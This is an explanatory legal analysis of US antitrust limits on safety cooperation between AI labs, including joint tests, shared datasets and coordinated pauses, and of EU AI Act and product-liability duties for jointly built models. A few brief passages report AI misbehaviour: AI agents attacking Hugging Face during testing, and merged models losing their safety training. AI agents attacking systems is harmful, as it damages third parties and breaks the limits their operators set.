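Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits any "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy" that restrains trade. A plaintiff first has to prove an agreement, so two rival laboratories don't break Section 1 if each independently delays a model because its tests went badly. But an agreement doesn't have to be written or secret, and a court can infer one from what companies say and do.

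Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can reply that it also helps competition, for example by producing a better product. The plaintiff can then argue that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. Defendants often win these cases, but litigation is slow and expensive.

A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means the court doesn't consider the reasons for them. They include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. If two competing bakers agree to bake less bread, they can't defend the agreement by showing that it improves public health.

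Exchanging information can also violate Section 1, even if the companies never agree on a price. A laboratory that learns its rival won't release a new model before March can delay its own model or keep its prices high until then, with less fear of losing customers. Future prices, release dates and customer lists are therefore much riskier to share than a method for detecting dangerous requests.

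The Justice Department and the FTC can both bring civil cases, but only the Justice Department can prosecute crimes. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and private plaintiffs who win get three times their losses. For example, if an illegal agreement reduced the value of ten million subscriptions by $1 a month for a year, the loss would be $120 million and the damages would be $360 million.

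### A joint test, a shared dataset and a joint model

A joint test like the one in 2025 is probably the legally safest kind of cooperation. The companies clearly have an agreement, but it doesn't limit what either may sell or charge, and each learns about faults it can fix. Felstead thinks most safety cooperation of this kind would survive a challenge. The risk would rise if the companies tested unreleased models, because each could work out what its rival was about to sell. They could reduce that risk by giving the models to an outside tester, who would report only the safety results.

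Laboratories that build a shared safety dataset from prompts attackers have used to get help with weapons need to share the prompts and the models' answers, but not the customers' names or the number of paying users. Providers that warn one another about distillation have to make the same distinction.

The laboratories also have to decide who else may use the data. Madhavi Singh raises this problem in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, when discussing Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Anthropic withheld a powerful model from the public but gave more than 40 companies access to find and fix security flaws. Google could therefore secure its browser before smaller competitors could. Singh warns that a court might see this as a group refusal to deal with outsiders, which can be illegal per se.

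That risk is probably lower if Anthropic alone chose the members, because US law usually lets a single company choose its customers. It would be higher if the members decided together whom to keep out. The same applies to a safety dataset, so laboratories could protect themselves by offering it to any developer that can store it securely.

Two laboratories might also train a model together, for example a filter that recognises requests for help with biological weapons. This is joint research, which courts normally judge under the rule of reason. Techniques that protect trade secrets, such as the secure aggregation used in MELLODDY, also reduce the antitrust risk because the companies exchange less information that could help them coordinate prices or releases.

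The companies would find it harder to defend a promise not to develop their own filters, since customers would lose the benefit of competing research. A joint model that replaced their main products would be the hardest to defend. ChatGPT and Claude would still compete if they shared a filter, but replacing both with a single model would be closer to a merger.

### An agreement to slow down

An agreement to slow down directly limits what the companies offer, so it could be illegal per se. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers are notified. They stop work on similar models until someone has investigated the problem and made it safe to continue. The legal risk depends on what commits them to stop:

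| Version | What makes the companies stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure only | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | A promise to one another | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells all of them to stop | Lower, but one company's failed test still limits the others' output |
| Law | A legal requirement | None for obeying it |

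The features that would make a pause work also make it easier to challenge in court. Each company wants firm promises, inspections and penalties for cheating before it gives up its own progress, but these terms are all evidence of an agreement.

Even if a court applied the rule of reason, it might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public.

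AI laboratories could reply that their situation is different because a badly designed bridge mainly endangers its users, while Amodei fears damage to people who have never bought an AI product. Courts also sometimes avoid the per se rule for arrangements they have little experience with, or where competitors have to cooperate for the product to exist. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), for example, the Supreme Court recognised that college teams can't sell football matches without agreeing on rules. That precedent helps the laboratories only a little, since they already sell competing models without agreeing on how fast to improve them.

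### How far the arguments in *Buist* reach

The complaint in *Buist* relies entirely on public statements and press reports. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes its claim that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance, and does not allege that their fears about safety are fake. If a court considered the agreement illegal per se, their motives wouldn't matter.

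The plaintiffs may have trouble showing what the companies agreed to do. Amodei doesn't say in his essay how much each company should slow down or from when, and he says that parts of the coordination need government support. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, not to release fewer models. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint has to do more than describe companies acting alike. But Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption and the weeks of private talks make an agreement more plausible. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which may be better evidence than the essay.

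The plaintiffs claim they were harmed by slower improvement, so the suit concerns only a slowdown. A joint test does not harm subscribers and may get them a better model. The same is true of a safety dataset or a jointly trained filter, unless the companies use it to limit their products.

Two of the complaint's arguments could still affect other projects. The plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. A laboratory that asked whether it could share a dataset might face the same argument, so its lawyers might advise it not to ask. That would be a bad result, and the inference is weak because careful companies also ask about lawful plans. US law generally protects companies that petition the government, but it doesn't protect any private agreement they make at the same time.

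The complaint also uses the talks Lehane disclosed. Meetings about testing are lawful in themselves, but if several companies delay models soon afterwards, a plaintiff will say they agreed to the delays at the meetings. Companies can defend themselves better if they keep an agenda and minutes, have antitrust lawyers present, and exclude staff who set prices or release dates.

### What lawful cooperation can rest on

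#### Open standards bodies

An open standards body lets competitors agree on technical rules in public, as 3GPP does for mobile networks. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge a standards body's work under the rule of reason. To qualify, the body must be open, balance the interests of different groups, decide by consensus and allow appeals. SAFA would not qualify if its three founders wrote the rules alone. This protection covers the body but not the companies that take part, so Google or OpenAI could still be sued over what they agreed there.

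#### Registered joint research

The NCRPA also protects joint research, including model testing and the exchange of research information. Courts apply the rule of reason instead of the per se rule to competitors who have a contract for such work. If the competitors notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a winning plaintiff can recover only the actual loss. In the ten-million-subscription example, damages would fall from $360 million to $120 million. Joint tests and jointly trained filters appear to fit the act well, but the act doesn't protect agreements that restrict what the participants sell, so it wouldn't cover a pause. Felstead suggests a narrow amendment to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.

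#### Guidance from the agencies

The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines had described "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally presume that a project was lawful. A research project could qualify if at least three other independent efforts could replace it. A project involving all the leading laboratories might have failed that test.

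The agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance on February 23, 2026. In its comment, the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argued that the central question is whether a project harms consumers, for example by limiting output or innovation, rather than whether competitors coordinate in some formal sense. In March, Felstead proposed in Lawfare that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. At the end of June, he was still describing new guidelines as a possibility.

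In the meantime, companies can describe a project to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the project. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly issued several for companies that made and distributed protective equipment and medicines. Singh thinks the same procedure could set limits for Project Glasswing. But neither a letter nor guidelines would bind private plaintiffs, so they would not have prevented *Buist*.

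#### An exemption or a legal duty

Only Congress can give the companies full protection. In 2015 it created an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for companies that exchange information or help one another to prevent, investigate or reduce dangers from the most advanced models. In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would also create exceptions for safety cooperation.

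An antitrust exemption for sharing information would help with datasets and incident reports. It should not extend to release dates or the pace of development, because competitors could then describe almost any agreement as a safety measure. A law that sets limits directly would be a better way to slow development, because the companies would not need permission to coordinate and elected officials would decide how much progress to give up. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said in September that passing any AI bill in the near term would be challenging.

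### EU rules on joint research

EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it allows those whose benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers. Regulation 2023/1066 exempts many joint research projects in advance. Competitors qualify if their combined share of the relevant market is at most 25% and all of them get full access to the final results. An agreement to fix prices or limit sales generally does not qualify. Two or three leading laboratories could easily exceed 25%, and would then have to judge for themselves whether their project meets the general test for allowing agreements.

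Constantin writes that no one in Europe can grant a waiver like the one Amodei wants. The European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but that guidance does not bind national courts. A pause that Congress exempted from US antitrust law could therefore still be illegal for the same companies in Europe.

### Whether antitrust law deters safety work

Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation they would allow. Felstead argues that legal uncertainty is enough to deter companies, even if they would win in court. A laboratory has to weigh a benefit that the whole public shares against years of litigation that it would pay for alone. It also can't rely on a friendly administration, because states and private plaintiffs can sue regardless of what the administration decides.

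The public record supports only part of this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, the Frontier Model Forum set up its information sharing, and three companies held weeks of talks, all without an antitrust exemption. Legal doubt evidently did not prevent the kinds of cooperation that carry the least legal risk. It may have prevented more ambitious ones, such as tests of unreleased models, but outsiders rarely hear about projects that lawyers stopped.

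Critics see the requests for an exemption as self-serving. Hanley and Rao (2026) call them a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI developer, describes the plan as "a cartel by another name". Ferguson objects that the companies want regulations that would make it harder for others to enter the market, while also wanting permission to coordinate with their existing rivals.

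Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown would make it harder for the leader's rivals to catch up. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. He presents this as a reason for companies to take part, but it also worries the critics. A company can sincerely want a rule that benefits it, so this doesn't show that he is insincere.

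Common safety standards can unintentionally shut out smaller firms. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of the annual income of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. SAFA's planners do not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of assessments. Those developers would avoid the cost at first but might later have to meet standards that their competitors wrote without them.

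SAFA could reduce this problem by giving smaller developers and outside experts votes from the start, and by basing its requirements on how dangerous a model is rather than on who made it. These changes would also bring it closer to the kind of standards body the NCRPA protects. The founders would have to accept slower decisions and less control, even though they say the danger is only months away.

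## The EU AI Act: who is responsible for a model with several makers

Companies that can lawfully build a model together still have to settle who is responsible for it. The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that make or use AI, and regulators can fine companies that breach those duties. A separate law, the new Product Liability Directive, covers compensation for people injured by defective products.

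### Three roles and their duties

A company is the provider of a general-purpose model if it develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

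The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the whole EU market or society. Its provider must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The open-source exemption does not apply to such models.

A system provider sells a product that contains a model, such as a chatbot or hiring software. Its duties are heaviest if the system is high-risk, for example if it screens job applicants. The provider must then manage risks, check its data, keep logs, monitor the system in use and report serious incidents.

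A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work, such as an employer with hiring software. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, oversee the system and tell the provider about serious incidents. One company can have all three roles.

### Dates and duties that changed in 2026

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

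| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of those models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products with their own safety rules | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The delay occurred partly because the technical standards were not ready. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline guide, *AI Act*. Providers that released a general-purpose model before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

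The Commission can already fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

The Commission considers a company that modifies another's model to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

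A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. If a second company trains all the parameters further on 20 billion tokens, it uses 8.4 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.13% of the original amount. It would need five trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Very few companies would do that, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

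However, the original developer may keep its training computation secret. If the second company can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the threshold with a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. The model in the example is below 10²⁵, so the threshold would fall from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²², and training on 79 billion tokens would be enough to make the second company a provider. The developer could prevent this by disclosing its training computation, which a partner should ask for in the contract.

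A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model poses a systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission, assess risks and report incidents.

The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say.

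### Four models with more than one maker

The table applies these rules to four arrangements, on the assumption that every model is general-purpose. Duties to assess risk and report incidents apply only to models with systemic risk and to high-risk systems.

| Arrangement | Who documents the training data | Who assesses risk and reports incidents | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student distilled from a licensed teacher | Each developer, for its own model | Each developer, for its own model | Whether a student that starts from the teacher's parameters is a new model |
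| Merge of two companies' models | Each company for its own model, and the merging company for its changes if it becomes a provider | The same companies | Whose computation counts towards the threshold |
| Federated model with no single owner | Usually the coordinator | Usually the coordinator | Whether members that sell their own copies are also providers |
| Router among three providers' models | Each provider, for its own model | Each provider for its own model, and the router's operator for a high-risk system | Who must assess the combination if its use is not high-risk |

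#### A distilled student

A small student model may fall outside the rules for general-purpose models. Training a student with three billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of a teacher's answers takes 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, less than 2% of the 10²³ in the Commission's rule of thumb. The computation used to train the teacher doesn't count. The Commission can still treat the student as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile, but the regulator would have to notice this itself.

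The computation used to generate the answers counts only towards the 10²⁵ test, and only if the answers are not public. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a teacher with a trillion parameters would need 2 × 10²³ operations to generate the 100 billion tokens. Even with these included, the student would be far below 10²⁵.

The student's developer may also have trouble getting information about the teacher. The Act requires the teacher's provider to inform companies that intend to build the teacher into their systems. It is unclear whether this includes a company that only trains on the teacher's answers, as Apple reportedly does with Gemini for some models, so such a company should secure the information by contract.

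#### A merged model

Averaging two models takes almost no computation, so the one-third test is hard to apply. The Commission includes the computation behind all the merged parameters when it checks a model against the 10²⁵ threshold. Suppose two companies start from the same base model, trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and each adds 0.2 × 10²⁴. If the base counts once, the total is 6.4 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. If the base counts twice, the total is 12.4 × 10²⁴, and the law presumes that the merged model poses a systemic risk. The guidelines don't settle this, but counting the base once makes more sense, because its developer trained it only once.

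The amount of computation is also a poor measure of how much a merge changes a model. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, one contributing model that no longer refused harmful requests was enough to undo much of a model's safety training. That looks like a significant change in risk, so the merging company should probably count as a provider regardless of the one-third test.

#### A federated model

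When a consortium has a general-purpose model developed and puts it on the market, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider. Depending on the facts, the provider may instead be the consortium. MELLODDY's network only predicted laboratory results, so it would not have counted as general-purpose, but a language model trained in the same way would.

The coordinator would have to summarise training data that secure aggregation prevents it from seeing. Members would need to supply descriptions, which the coordinator could not check against the data. It could at least test the finished model for risks.

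The members may have duties of their own. In the Commission's view, a company can put a model on the market just by using it internally for something essential to its products. If ten members each use or sell a copy under their own names, the Commission's guidelines don't make clear whether there is one provider or ten.

#### A router

Choosing among three companies' models doesn't modify any of them. Each company remains the provider of its own model, and the company that sells the combined product is the provider of the system.

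Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that a system of interacting models can have different risks from the individual models, so someone needs to analyse the whole system. The Act requires this only of providers of high-risk systems. If an ordinary chatbot routes questions among three models, each developer can meet its duties without anyone testing the combination. Pinsent Masons reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems address components that jointly influence a decision. This helps only if the decision is in a high-risk area.

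### What Article 25 lets a downstream company obtain

Article 25 of the Act governs high-risk systems that depend on other companies' work. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that adapts a general chatbot to screen job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

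The chatbot's original provider is then no longer responsible for the new system but has to help the employer. Under the 2026 amendments, as published in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this includes supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating beforehand that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

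The article also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool or service used in that system. The agreement must cover the information, access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amended text names AI models. Suppliers of free open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt.

Trade secrets limit these duties, but the clause protecting them appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers paragraph 2, on help from the original provider, and paragraph 3, which contains no duty to share anything, but not paragraph 4, on written agreements with suppliers. According to the Act's introduction, suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets, so a court would probably protect trade secrets under paragraph 4 as well as paragraph 2.

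Schnurr describes several reasons why a downstream company may still not get what it needs:

- It may have no contract with a supplier further up the chain, or not know who that supplier is.
- Logs may exist only on the servers of the company that runs the model.
- The Act requires the system's provider to investigate serious incidents, but gives suppliers no separate duty to help.
- A web service that an AI agent contacts while working may not know that it is part of a high-risk system.

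Schnurr recommends passing information along existing contracts, with each supplier collecting what it needs from its own suppliers. This would be much easier than making an agreement with every company in the chain. But Schnurr would also limit the legal duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, so companies further up the chain would be bound only by what their customers negotiated. Apple and Microsoft, which supply AI to other companies and could benefit from that limit, are among the companies that supported the series in which the paper appeared, though the paper states that its views are the author's own.

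Schnurr suggests that a supplier could show sensitive details to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of its customer. The companies could arrange for a third party by contract, but showing the details to a regulator would need official guidance.

In practice, a downstream company can probably get test results, descriptions of the data and warnings about known faults, but it has little chance of getting parameters or the training data itself. If a supplier refuses to cooperate, the company can choose another, and it can complain to the EU's AI Office if a provider of a general-purpose model breaches its own duties. A small customer of a leading laboratory will have less bargaining power than Apple has with Google. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms, which could help. In June 2026 it was still preparing guidelines on duties along the supply chain, according to CERRE's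 *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

### Product liability for combined models

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to adopt new product liability rules by December 9, 2026, for products that companies put on the market after that date. The old rules continue to cover earlier products. Some countries will be late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament on December 4. A directive doesn't normally bind private companies until a country writes it into national law, so people injured in late countries may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

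Under the directive, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. According to the official text from the Council of the EU, software is a product even if customers use it only through the cloud, and an AI provider counts as a manufacturer.

If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the injured person can claim from the maker of either one. A company that sells a system built on someone else's model therefore can't avoid a claim by referring an injured customer to the model's developer. If the model came free from a non-commercial project, only the seller is liable.

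A company that contributes only data may be less exposed to liability. Information is not a product under the directive, although a continuous supply of data, such as traffic reports for a navigation system, can count as a component. Qualcomm sent Nokia its dataset in a single delivery, so the dataset may be closer to information than to a component. No court has decided how this distinction applies to training data.

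#### Shared liability and defences

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can demand the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then try to recover part of it from the others.

The developer of a component can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the manufacturer's instructions. If the models behind a router are safe alone but fail together, their three developers could each use this defence, but the router's seller could not. The injured person could still claim from the seller, even if nobody could trace the fault to one model.

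#### Evidence

Once a claim is plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The company may try to rebut either presumption.

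Trade secrets don't prevent disclosure, but the court can restrict who sees them. A seller can disclose only what it has, which may not include its partner's parameters or logs, so the claimant would do better to sue both companies. The seller is also at risk if its partner withholds evidence that might have disproved the presumption.

#### Losses outside the directive

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. Only individuals can claim, and not for purely financial loss, invasions of privacy or discrimination. A patient harmed by the wrong dose can claim, but an applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring system must rely on other laws. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the same limit applies to AI agents, so a company that sells one under its brand is liable for injuries but not for money the agent loses.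 At JPMorgan, the client bears the agent's losses.

These rules also do not cover a product that nobody has put on the market, so they would usually exclude incidents during testing, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. They would exclude that attack anyway because it harmed a company.

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament who supports new rules. Parliament's centrist parties are divided over whether to revive the liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

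### How contracts move the cost

Two companies can agree by contract which of them finally pays for an injury, but the contract can't reduce what the injured person may claim. Suppose a company sells software that calculates insulin doses using a supplier's model. A fault in the model injures a patient, and a court holds both companies liable for €100,000. The patient can still claim the full amount, even if the companies' contract requires the supplier to repay the seller only up to €40,000 for such faults.

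| Situation | Patient receives | Seller pays in the end | Supplier pays in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies can pay, and the patient claims from the seller | €100,000 | €60,000 | €40,000 |
| The supplier is bankrupt | €100,000 | €100,000 | €0 |
| The seller is bankrupt | €100,000 | €0 | €100,000 |
| The supplier is a small company, and the seller has waived repayment | €100,000 | €100,000 | €0 |

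If the seller is bankrupt, the €40,000 limit doesn't help the supplier, because the patient never agreed to it. The last row reflects a special rule that lets a small software company agree with the manufacturer that it won't have to repay anything. Without this rule, a start-up might not risk supplying a component to a much larger company.

Companies have less freedom to reassign duties under the AI Act. Article 25 lets them divide the duties differently by contract when one company puts its name on another's high-risk system. In most other cases, a company can pay someone else to write the documentation or monitor the system but remains responsible for the result.

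### US law

The United States has no federal counterpart to either law. Product liability is mainly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, along with a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. This was an early ruling by one trial court. Many states also limit joint liability, so a claimant may recover only part of the loss if one company is bankrupt. But US claimants can usually demand more documents from defendants before trial than claimants in most of Europe can.

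### Whether the law needs one identifiable maker

Critics object that the Act's fixed roles don't match how companies build AI. Schnurr writes that real supply chains are often far more complex and change faster than the roles allow for. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes companies that fine-tune models from those that integrate them into products. The Act calls companies that integrate models downstream providers, but it doesn't specify when a company that fine-tunes a model becomes its provider, so the Commission had to suggest a threshold. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for providers of general-purpose models, deals with one company at a time. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to divide risk oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, but only among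 people within one provider.

Partners can choose one company to act as provider and name it in their contract. This fits the Commission's view that a consortium's coordinator is usually the provider, and it gives regulators and customers one company to contact. The Product Liability Directive also removes much of the incentive to name a company with no money, since an injured person can still claim from the other manufacturers.

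But naming a company in a contract doesn't give it the means to carry out its duties. The company must be able to test the whole system, get logs from its partners after an incident, learn of updates in advance and take the product off the market. Partners that insist on secrecy may refuse some of these rights, although an outside auditor or trusted hardware could replace some of the access. The Commission also looks at the facts of each case, so a company that controls the model can't avoid responsibility by relying on a contract that names someone else.
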